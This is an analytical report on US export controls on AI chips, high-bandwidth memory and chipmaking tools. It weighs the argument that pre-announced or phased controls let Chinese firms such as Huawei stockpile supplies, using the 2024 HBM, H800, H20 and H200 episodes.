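# The stockpiling argument against phased or pre-announced AI chip export controls

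## How US chip controls take effect and where the delays arise

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. Critics of the timing of these restrictions argue that Chinese firms learn of a restriction weeks or months before sales have to stop, and use the time to stockpile what they will need for years. The best-known critics are Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Most people who make this stockpiling argument support export controls and want them to take effect sooner.

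In this report, the notice window is the time between when a buyer learns that a control is likely and the day sales must stop. A stockpile is a supply of goods that a firm buys beyond its current needs because it expects to lose access to them. Large purchases before a deadline are therefore not enough to show stockpiling, since the buyer may have had immediate uses for everything it bought.

The agency that writes and enforces the controls is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department.

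### The controlled goods

An AI chip contains a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. The chips that matter most in this dispute are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the A100 and H100, and Huawei's Ascend line, the main Chinese alternative. A Chinese firm that cannot buy finished chips can try to buy dies and memory and assemble them. If it cannot buy the parts, it can try to buy the machines to make them. BIS now controls goods at each of these levels, though it did not impose all the controls at once.

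High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters because a fast processor with slow memory sits idle while it waits for data. No company can afford that in a data centre that costs billions of dollars, as Allen explains in CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. He cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis's chief executive, Dylan Patel, that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

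BIS grades HBM by dividing a stack's bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, by its area, in square millimetres. A stack that moves 400 gigabytes a second and covers 100 square millimetres would score 4. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), stacks that score above 2 require a licence, a threshold that covered every kind of HBM then in production. An exception lets some sellers ship stacks that score below 3.3 directly to a packaging site. According to Allen, this means Chinese buyers can still get HBM2, which dates from 2016, under tight conditions, but nothing newer.

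Logic dies come from foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. The leading foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei later had Ascend dies made there anyway by using other design firms as go-betweens, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Allen considers SMIC more or less the only company in China that could make such chips.

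The machines include tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers of material, but the most contested are lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns with light. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Immersion DUV scanners, which use deep ultraviolet light, are one generation behind. They can still produce 7-nanometre chips if the factory builds up each fine pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. SMIC has made AI chips for Huawei this way.

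Stockpiles of chips, components and machines run down differently. A finished chip can be used for years. An HBM stack or a logic die goes into one product, so a stockpile of them amounts to a fixed number of future chips. A machine produces chips for as long as its owner can keep it running, which requires outside servicing that, unlike spare parts, can't be stockpiled. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) stresses how much after-sales support advanced tools need, and the October 2022 rule bars US persons from providing that support to advanced Chinese factories without a licence.

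### The legal instruments

US chip controls are licence requirements, though US officials and journalists often call them a ban. The exporter must apply to BIS, which announces in advance how it will judge applications. For most advanced goods bound for Chinese buyers, BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses by default but can make exceptions. The presumption can depend on who owns the buyer. For HBM, Covington notes, BIS presumes approval if neither the buyer nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China.

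BIS can change its licensing policy without changing the list of controlled goods. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall below the earlier limits, and in August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) changed the review policy again. One of its conditions caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers for use in the United States. A Chinese firm deciding how much to stockpile has to consider that the policy may loosen as well as tighten.

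Controls also differ in what triggers them. A country-wide control applies to sales of any item above a technical threshold to any buyer in China. For AI chips and advanced HBM, it also covers Chinese-headquartered companies' operations abroad, so Huawei cannot buy them through a subsidiary in Vietnam. An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the goods. Many chipmaking tools work equally well for older and advanced chips, and a US firm may sell them to a Chinese factory unless it knows that the factory makes advanced chips. This type of control therefore relies heavily on the buyer's honesty, and industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had used shell companies and partner firms to deceive US exporters.

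An end-user control requires a licence for exports to particular organisations, which BIS names on the Entity List. Its weakness is that it covers only the organisations listed. The Congressional Research Service recounts that Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and that Honor, which BIS never listed, resumed its partnerships with US and foreign suppliers.

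These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in the United States, because the leading GPUs and most HBM come from Asia. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to foreign-made goods that contain US technology or were produced with it. BIS used the rule in 2020 to control chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei. In October 2022 it applied the rule to advanced GPUs bound for China. Because all chip factories use at least some US equipment, this covered every such GPU, wherever it was made. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with US equipment. Allen observes that this could conceivably cover any company's tools, although BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan and most of the European Union.

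BIS's quickest instrument is the is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a named company immediately, without a published rule. In May 2025, BIS used such letters to require makers of chip-design software to obtain licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

None of these instruments requires BIS to warn anyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to impose changes without prior notice and comment, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The December 2024 and November 2026 rules were both "interim final" rules, meaning that BIS issued binding text first and took comments afterwards. When buyers had warning, it came from how officials drafted, discussed and phased in a rule, or from what they left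 out of it.

### Four sources of delay

Drafting a control takes months and involves many people. The Congressional Research Service notes that this process may alert firms to coming controls and let Chinese companies stockpile chips and machines. It adds that antitrust terms China imposed in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, which may help them stockpile.

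The November 2026 rule on remote access, which covers Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, was unusually visible before its release. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* disclosed the draft. On 28 August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report that officials might show it to trade groups as early as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported another leak shortly before the rule came out.

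Such signals are unreliable, however. The August report named Thailand and Singapore as targets, but the final rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil. In March 2026 the Commerce Department put forward a tiered licensing scheme for AI chips and dropped it just over a week later. A buyer who acts on a leak will therefore sometimes buy goods early when it could have waited.

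A rule can be in effect while exporters remain free to sell, because the deadline for compliance can come later. For example, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment and with the new foreign direct product rules. That left 29 days of lawful sales. New guidance on suspicious orders applied from the first day, as did a separate rule that added 140 organisations to the Entity List, so BIS was able to impose some parts of the package at once and chose to delay others.

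Savings clauses, which let goods already in transit be delivered, and temporary general licences can prolong sales further. Suspending a rule does the same on a larger scale. In September 2025 BIS published a rule that extended Entity List controls to affiliates of listed firms. It suspended the rule that November, and the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. This gives the affiliates that the rule would cover about fourteen months to buy, with the text of the control already public.

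**Known loopholes** are gaps in the last rule that let sales continue before anyone has announced a restriction on the goods. After the October 2022 rules, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between its GPUs from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. BIS took about a year to control them. The loophole for HBM lasted longer. The October 2022 and October 2023 rules restricted AI logic chips but placed no country-wide limit on the memory, so Chinese firms could buy it in very large volumes until December 2024.

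Remote computing is an older gap in the controls. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Rasser and Wolf pointed out in December 2022 that Chinese developers could use computing systems outside China, and BIS issued an interim final rule on remote access nearly four years later.

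Purchases through a loophole support the stockpiling argument less clearly than purchases before a deadline. Some buyers will have bought extra because they expected the loophole to close, but others were simply buying the best product legally available, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell the two groups apart.

**Allied governments.** According to Rasser and Wolf, companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands supply about 90% of the machines used to make advanced chips. A US rule that binds only US companies therefore leaves other sellers in the market. In October 2022, BIS restricted only US-made tools that had no foreign equivalent. Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes within months. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expected an agreement with the Japanese and Dutch governments to take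 up to nine months.

The foreign direct product rule can remove this delay, though this causes some diplomatic friction. When BIS controlled HBM in December 2024, it used the rule to bind Samsung and SK Hynix on the same date as Micron, without waiting for South Korea to legislate.

### Dates of the main rounds

In the table, "publication" is the date a rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. This can be several days after BIS releases the text. For the October 2022 and October 2023 entries, the last column gives the month in which the Nvidia chips concerned came under control, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). A dash means that the CRS report doesn't give the date. Leaks don't appear in the official record, so a dash under "first public signal" doesn't show that a rule surprised buyers.

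| Round | First public signal | Publication | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, 2020 | — | 19 May 2020 | — |
| October 2022 | — | 13 October 2022 (issued 7 October) | October 2022 |
| October 2023 | — | 25 October 2023 | November 2023 |
| December 2024 | — | 5 December 2024 (effective 2 December) | 31 December 2024 for most controls |
| H20, April 2025 | — | No published rule; Nvidia filing of 9 April 2025 | On notice to Nvidia, April 2025 |
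| Remote access, November 2026 | 28 August 2026 (press report) | 19 November 2026 (filed 16 November) | 19 November 2026; 17 February 2027 for existing data centres |

The Congressional Research Service's chronology of Nvidia chips dates the H20 restriction to May 2025. April is the better date, because the chronology cites Nvidia's securities filing of 9 April for the licence requirement.

The last row contains two deadlines because BIS treated new shipments and existing services differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, confirms that the rule took effect on publication. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from then to obtain a licence. Counting from the press report of 28 August, the notice period was 83 days for new shipments and is 173 days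 for those data centres. An attentive buyer could have expected such a restriction much earlier, because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, had already aimed to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips through cloud services.

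## The case that advance notice weakens the controls

Gregory Allen has made the fullest statement of the stockpiling argument. In the December 2024 CSIS paper on that month's controls, he called the delay between US intentions becoming clear and the rules taking effect one of the greatest weaknesses in the American approach. Three months later, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he wrote that it was as though officials had debated whether to launch a surprise attack and had settled on "attacking without the surprise". He repeated the line before a House subcommittee on 8 April 2025 and called this "the worst of all the choices you could have made", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities*.

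### The argument step by step

Chinese buyers see a control coming because so many people have to agree on it first. Allen explained this to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis on the day BIS released the December 2024 rules, in a conversation published in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024). Officials negotiate with other US agencies, with US industry and with allied governments, above all Japan and the Netherlands. The result is more than 200 pages of rules and a full year between updates, while Chinese customers and their suppliers constantly look for gaps. A gap can stay open even after officials notice it. Former officials told Allen they had recognised the H800 problem by December 2022, ten months before BIS acted.

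Buyers can sometimes anticipate controls without a leak. Allen notes that CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, reportedly began buying equipment for producing HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested that HBM was a logical next target. This complicates his case a little, since secrecy inside BIS would not stop outsiders from guessing.

Buyers who expect a control purchase chips faster than they use them. Allen describes stockpiling as China's first tactic each time, and his earliest example is Huawei, which bought a multiyear supply of critical US chips before the United States tightened its Entity List controls in 2020. Allen gives no quantities. Huawei was already on the Entity List, so it had more reason than most firms to expect further restrictions.

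Sellers also have reason to hurry, because they would lose the revenue from any unit they don't ship before the deadline. Samsung was an extreme case in 2024. Patel said that Samsung's HBM wasn't good enough for Nvidia's best products, and that China was Samsung's largest HBM customer, with about 30% of its sales. Much of what Samsung sold there was HBM2E, an older type that Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted. Patel said BIS had allowed a month before compliance because Samsung had existing inventory and nowhere else to send it.

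Finally, after the deadline, a chip designer with stockpiled memory can keep selling chips and improving its software while Chinese suppliers learn to make the memory themselves. Allen concedes that stockpiling limits the damage to US sellers and their Chinese customers. But he argues that it also makes China's path to self-sufficiency, which he regards as the greatest long-term threat, easier and less painful. He would therefore accept simpler rules if they came sooner, and he considers a delay for further consultation a policy decision in itself.

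### The arithmetic

How much a buyer can accumulate depends on its buying rate, its use rate and the length of the notice window:

stockpile = (buying rate − use rate) × notice window

months of cover = stockpile ÷ use rate

Suppose a firm uses 100,000 memory stacks a month and learns of a control five months before it takes effect. If the firm can buy 300,000 stacks a month, it will have 1 million spare stacks by then, enough for ten months. With one month's notice, it would have 200,000, enough for two months.

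How fast the firm can buy matters as much as how much notice it gets. If the supplier is nearly sold out and the firm can get only 120,000 stacks a month, five months' notice lets it stockpile only one month's supply, so the long window does little harm. But even a short window can do a lot of harm if the supplier has a large inventory.

The formula treats the use rate as fixed, which it rarely is. If a firm doubles its production after the deadline, a ten-month stockpile lasts five months. A firm can also make its stockpile last longer by switching some products to a different component, as Huawei later did.

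### The HBM stockpile of 2024

Chinese firms' purchases of HBM before December 2024 are the critics' strongest example, because the warning was long and specific and there is at least a rough estimate of what they bought.

A first signal came in June in a Bloomberg story, which SupplyChainBrain ran as *U.S. Weighs More Limits on China’s Access to Chips Needed for AI*. The story was mainly about a new transistor design, but it also mentioned "early-stage conversations" about limiting HBM exports. Its sources did not know whether the talks would lead to a rule. Van Gerven (2024) reported the news to the chip industry on 12 June in *US mulls gate-all-around, HBM export curbs*.

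Allen's two papers describe the same few days, although the first credits the main leak to Reuters in late July and the second credits it to Bloomberg in August. Bloomberg published the original story, *U.S. weighs new restrictions on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024), on 31 July. According to the story, the rule would cover HBM2 and all newer memory, bind three named suppliers, and arrive as soon as late August. Reuters' *US mulls new curbs on China's access to AI memory chips* (2024) relayed the story the same day, and Reuters also had a report from its own sources that week.

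On 6 August Reuters reported, in a story Dawn published as *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), that the stockpiling was already under way. Reuters cited three people who said that Huawei, Baidu and various start-ups were buying Samsung's HBM in anticipation of US curbs. Tencent and even satellite manufacturers were buying too, and most of the demand was for HBM2E. Reuters described the volume as hard to estimate and said the companies had stepped up their buying "since early this year", months before either leak. Some of that early buying may have met ordinary demand from a growing AI industry, and some of it anticipated a control that nobody had yet reported.

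The rule was then delayed by more than three months. American chip equipment makers spent that time arguing against restrictions that their foreign rivals would not face, and Japan and the Netherlands had not agreed to the toughest limits, according to Fortune's *US Preps China Chip Curbs That Stop Short of Early Proposals* (2024). By 27 November, Fortune was citing a Wired report that the rules could come as soon as the following Monday. The Bureau of Industry and Security released them that Monday, 2 December. The notice window, from Bloomberg's detailed story to the compliance date the bureau set, was 153 days. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the conversation with Allen and Patel, predicted on the day of release that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays.

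Nine months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China had bought 13 million HBM stacks in total, with 11.4 million supplied directly by Samsung, including 7 million between the announcement and the compliance date. Patel and colleagues blamed the US government and the media for broadcasting the restrictions for many months beforehand.

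Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, and the 7 million from the last month are enough for about 875,000. Some chips fail during packaging, when the manufacturer joins the memory to the logic dies. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived this step, which would reduce the totals to about 1.2 million and 660,000 working chips. Huawei also needed logic dies, and it had more than 2 million from TSMC.

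### How reliable is the figure of 7 million?

The striking claim that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in a month deserves some suspicion, because it comes from a single firm and the report is inconsistent about the period. Patel and colleagues first place the shipments in the "1-month gap" before compliance, but a few lines later they write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter".

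AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) repeats the figure of 7 million stacks, values them at more than $1 billion, and adds 6 million that Chinese firms had bought earlier. Its totals of 13 million stacks and 1.6 million Ascend chips match those from SemiAnalysis, so it is probably repeating that estimate rather than providing a separate count.

Samsung's total output is another reason to doubt that it shipped seven million stacks in 29 days. By SemiAnalysis's numbers, Samsung sent China 4.4 million stacks before the final rush. If it did so over the first eleven months of 2024, it shipped about 400,000 a month to China. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year, so its total output would have been around 1.3 million stacks a month. At that rate, seven million stacks would be more than five months of Samsung's entire production. This calculation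 is rough because China's share of revenue may differ from its share of units, and output was growing. But even if Samsung's output was twice as high, it would have had to ship more than two and a half months' production in 29 days.

It could have done that only by using up existing inventory. Patel's remark about unsold HBM2E makes this possible, but a quarter is a more plausible timeframe than a month.

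The timing of the shipments affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the problem. If 7 million stacks left in December, the delayed compliance date caused most of the damage, and BIS could have prevented it by making the HBM controls binding at once. If the shipments were spread across the whole quarter, the leaks and the months of delay after August were more to blame.

Some evidence separate from SemiAnalysis's count supports the overall size of the stockpile. Before SemiAnalysis published, industry sources had told CSIS that Huawei held enough HBM for at least a full year of planned production, most of it from Samsung. In testimony a month after the CSIS paper, Allen spoke of a "multi-year stockpile".

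### How long the stockpile lasted

The main reply to the critics is that Huawei used up the memory. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, modelled how fast a stockpile of the same 13 million stacks would shrink. It took that figure as given, so its work doesn't test it.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It estimates that in late 2024 and 2025 Huawei made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, which use four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, which use eight. If one package in five fails, that production consumed 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. If the production took roughly fourteen months, Huawei used about 540,000 stacks a month, and its whole share would last about nineteen months at that pace. A nineteen-month supply fits "at least a full year" better than "multi-year".

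Patel and colleagues had expected the foreign HBM to run out sooner, by the end of 2025. They forecast that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without smuggling China would produce fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million units, nearly double the 800,000 it gives for 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million. Much of the difference comes from a change of design:

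| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | What was left of the Samsung stockpile | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from Chinese makers | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The figure for the 910C is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that smuggled HBM went into some of the 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

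The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts to AI models, which depends less on bandwidth than generating the answers does. Huawei thus kept production up partly by accepting a less versatile chip.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in computing power, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and these on-paper figures ignore Nvidia's better software. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also finds Huawei falling further behind. It puts the best US chips at about five times as powerful as Huawei's, with the gap on course to reach seventeen times by 2027. If Huawei had turned all 13 million stacks into 910Cs, they would have matched about 1 million H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, or between two and three weeks of Nvidia's 2026 production.

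The HBM control therefore worked, but late. Patel and colleagues estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, several times its current output. They also reported that Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks. China would have had little reason to ask if the stockpile had met its needs.

The delay helped Huawei a great deal, though. Chinese factories made very little HBM in 2025, so without foreign memory Huawei could have built few 910Cs that year. Epoch AI's numbers show that even in 2026, chips that use the old Samsung stacks account for nearly two-fifths of Huawei's computing power. Meanwhile CXMT has been expanding, and SemiAnalysis expects its HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The stockpile covered much, but not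 all, of the time Chinese suppliers needed to replace it.

Allen never claimed that stockpiles would let Huawei catch up, so the comparison with Nvidia does not really rebut his argument. In the March 2025 paper, he wrote that export controls could "at best slow and disrupt" China's efforts, and that the United States could not realistically expect to lead in AI by more than a year or two. If he is right about the lead, a control that starts to constrain China a year or more late loses much of its value.

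## The case for giving notice, and whether surprise would have stopped the buying

Acting sooner also has drawbacks. Allied governments need time to adopt matching controls, exporters need time to work out what a rule covers, and sellers lose less money if they can fill existing orders.

### Why officials give notice

If only American firms stop selling, Chinese buyers can turn to suppliers in other countries, so the control costs US companies revenue and denies China little. On 7 December 2024, five days after BIS released that year's rules, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave this reason for working with other governments. She told a defence forum that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Allen quotes her remarks in his CSIS paper from that month.

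Allied rules did differ a great deal. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* compares them as they stood after the October 2023 round. Japan had no equivalent of the Entity List, required licences for 23 types of technology, and did not name China as a country of concern. Dutch controls covered only a few products.

There is some evidence that foreign suppliers do step in. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) estimates that US chip exports to China have fallen by 22% to 36% since 2020 and says that other countries supplied the chipmaking equipment. In an August 2026 US-China Business Council survey of member firms waiting for export licences, 82% said that a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order, according to the opinion article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026). The council's members want to sell to China, so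 they have an interest in giving that answer. Both sources also object to the controls themselves, which is a separate issue from their timing.

The argument about allies is stronger for machines than for memory. The HBM control bound the two Korean suppliers on the same date as Micron, so no major foreign seller was free to replace an American one. Consulting allies can weaken a rule as well as delay it. Allen cites an unconfirmed DigiTimes report that Japan argued forcefully against putting the memory maker CXMT on the Entity List, and BIS left CXMT off. Confidential talks between governments give buyers no notice unless somebody leaks them.

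The second reason for delay is complexity. The Bureau of Industry and Security tries to restrict advanced chipmaking without disrupting ordinary trade, and it acknowledged in the December 2024 rule that such "calibrated controls" tend to be more complex than broad ones. The bureau has fewer than 600 employees and relies on exporters to screen their own customers. An exporter who misreads a rule may break the law or turn away lawful business.

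But complexity is a poor explanation for the 29-day delay on the HBM limit, because harder parts of the rule applied on the first day. These included eight new warning signs, which require exporters to judge, for example, whether a distributor with no factory has a plausible reason to order chipmaking tools. The HBM limit requires a seller only to divide one number by another. Few firms had to learn it, since three companies dominate the market, and BIS expected only ten notifications under the HBM exception.

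The remaining reason to give notice is financial. Allen accepts that stockpiling limits sellers' losses, and the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, shows how large those losses can be. When the US government imposed a licence requirement on the chip without a notice period in April 2025, Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion hit in a single quarter, according to a Nikkei Asia story that the news site KrASIA republished. *Balancing the Ledger* warns that lost Chinese revenue also reduces what US firms can spend on research.

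A seller with other customers loses much less. In his March 2025 paper for CSIS, Allen points out that Nvidia had had more buyers than chips since 2022, so any top GPU it could not sell in China would go to someone else. Notice helps sellers most when they hold goods that only Chinese firms want, such as the H20 or Samsung's older HBM, but sellers also have the most reason to rush those goods out before a deadline.

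Firms with goods already on the way have separate protection. The savings clause in the December 2024 rule let shipments that were in transit on 6 January 2025 arrive as late as 3 February, nine weeks after the rule took effect. BIS could have kept that clause and still stopped new shipments of HBM at once.

### What the law requires

BIS chose to give those 29 days. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait before the final rule takes effect. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from these steps, and BIS cited that exemption in the December 2024 rule. It also claimed the Administrative Procedure Act's separate exemption for military and foreign affairs functions.

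Section 1762 also exempts export controls from judicial review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an exporter can't use that act to challenge a control for taking effect too abruptly. The section requires advance notice only to two congressional committees and sets no minimum notice period.

The previous statute supported public comment slightly more than Section 1762 does. Its text, under the U.S. Code heading *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, contained much the same exemption, but it also recorded Congress's intent that agencies propose export controls for public comment before they took effect, "to the extent practicable". Section 1762 has no such statement.

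### Buying without an announcement

If BIS may legally surprise buyers, the remaining question is whether surprise would make them buy less. That depends on what they already expect.

A firm gains from buying early if the chance of a control, multiplied by what the firm would lose without the goods, exceeds the cost of buying early. Suppose buying a chip a year ahead costs $2,000 in interest and lost value, and going without it would cost $10,000. The firm should buy early if it thinks the chance of a control is above 20%. A leak that raises the firm's estimate from 10% to 80% causes the purchase. If the firm already thought the chance was 50%, the leak may make it hurry, but it would have bought the chip early anyway.

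Some Chinese firms were worried enough about export controls to act years before the controls reached them. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, cites Nikkei Asia on YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, which began a campaign in 2019 to remove American suppliers from its production. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, and YMTC formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant US export controls applied to the company at the time, and BIS did not put it on the Entity List until December 2022.

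Allen attributes the campaign to "fear of future controls" and traces that fear to April 2018, when the United States restricted sales to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. A month later, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, said the incident had shown that advanced mobile payments were not enough for China to compete without its own chips and operating systems.

This case counts against the critics' argument, because nobody had leaked a rule against YMTC and even complete secrecy in Washington would not have prevented its campaign. It is weaker evidence about stockpiling, though, because YMTC was replacing its suppliers, which a firm can start doing without knowing which product the United States will restrict next. To stockpile, a firm has to choose a product and pay for it, and a specific warning, such as the HBM leaks of 2024, makes that choice much easier.

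### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The A800 and H800 stayed legal for a year because officials misjudged how quickly Nvidia could adapt. The October 2022 rule set limits on processing power and the speed of the link between chips. Government sources told CSIS that the rule's drafters expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip around the limits.

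They did not know that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on A100s, which slowed the link between chips without reducing their processing power. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering. Allen cites reporting by The Information that these chips were so similar to the originals that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while they were on sale. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab, says it trained its V3 model on H800s.

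Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China from the end of October 2022 to the end of October 2023. That figure includes chips that few customers use for AI, and Allen found no precise sales figures for the A800 and H800. If sales ran at an even pace, about $7.5 billion came after December 2022, when officials already knew of the problem.

Secrecy would have prevented few of these sales, because buyers wanted the chips even without advance warning. A correction in early 2023 would have prevented most of them, whether or not BIS announced it in advance. The episode therefore supports Allen's complaint that the government is slow more strongly than his complaint that it gives warning.

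### The rush for the H20

The H20 restriction of April 2025 is the best test of surprise because it had no formal notice period, but buyers still expected it. The Information reported that Chinese companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a potential ban. Nvidia's total sales in China were $17 billion in the entire previous financial year.

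However, Chinese firms seem to have received only part of what they ordered before the restriction. Nikkei Asia's sources said that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had asked for about one million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. One source valued these rush orders at more than $12 billion and said that several billion dollars' worth had shipped before the restriction. The orders probably overlap with the $16 billion, so adding the two figures would double-count some chips. The rush order figures imply a price of at least $12,000 a chip, which would put deliveries at a few hundred thousand chips at most, or several months' supply rather than the year's worth the firms wanted.

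Some of this demand was ordinary, because DeepSeek's rise early in 2025 had sharply increased Chinese firms' need for computing power. In February, Tencent began building DeepSeek's technology into WeChat, its main app. But the three companies had started preparing in 2024 for a possible curb. A year's supply by the end of May also looks excessive unless they expected to use chips more than twice as fast as before. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that every major firm had been stockpiling the H20, and that the curb "was widely anticipated across the industry".

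Chinese firms placed orders even without formal notice, but the immediate licence requirement stopped Nvidia from delivering much of what they had ordered. HBM buyers had anticipated the control on HBM in much the same way a few months earlier, and BIS then gave Samsung another month to ship. This suggests that when sales must stop matters more than whether buyers are surprised. The comparison is rough, since Samsung may have had more unsold stock to ship than Nvidia did.

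### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

The same stockpile includes the 2 million or more logic dies that Huawei got from TSMC, though it acquired them differently. Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so they were enough for about a million chips before packaging losses.

Huawei ordered the dies through shell companies, in breach of the 2020 restrictions, so a shorter notice window would have made no difference. The failure was in enforcement, and critics who attribute the dies to advance notice are mistaken. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, TSMC stopped production for the shell companies as soon as it discovered the fraud. In January 2025 the Commerce Department responded with a rule that in effect limits advanced production to a list of approved chip designers.

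The dies do add to the case against the HBM delay, though. A million 910Cs need 8 million memory stacks, and Huawei could still buy that memory legally until the end of 2024. If BIS had controlled HBM earlier, Huawei might have had many illegally obtained dies and too little memory to use them.

### The H200s in Hong Kong

The stockpiling argument assumes that Chinese firms will buy as much as they can while a product is legal, but in 2026 the Chinese government held them back. The Trump administration had agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers. Yet in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

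The first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's US-approved allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. If Kessler's account was also right, nearly all the chips in Hong Kong had arrived in less than four months.

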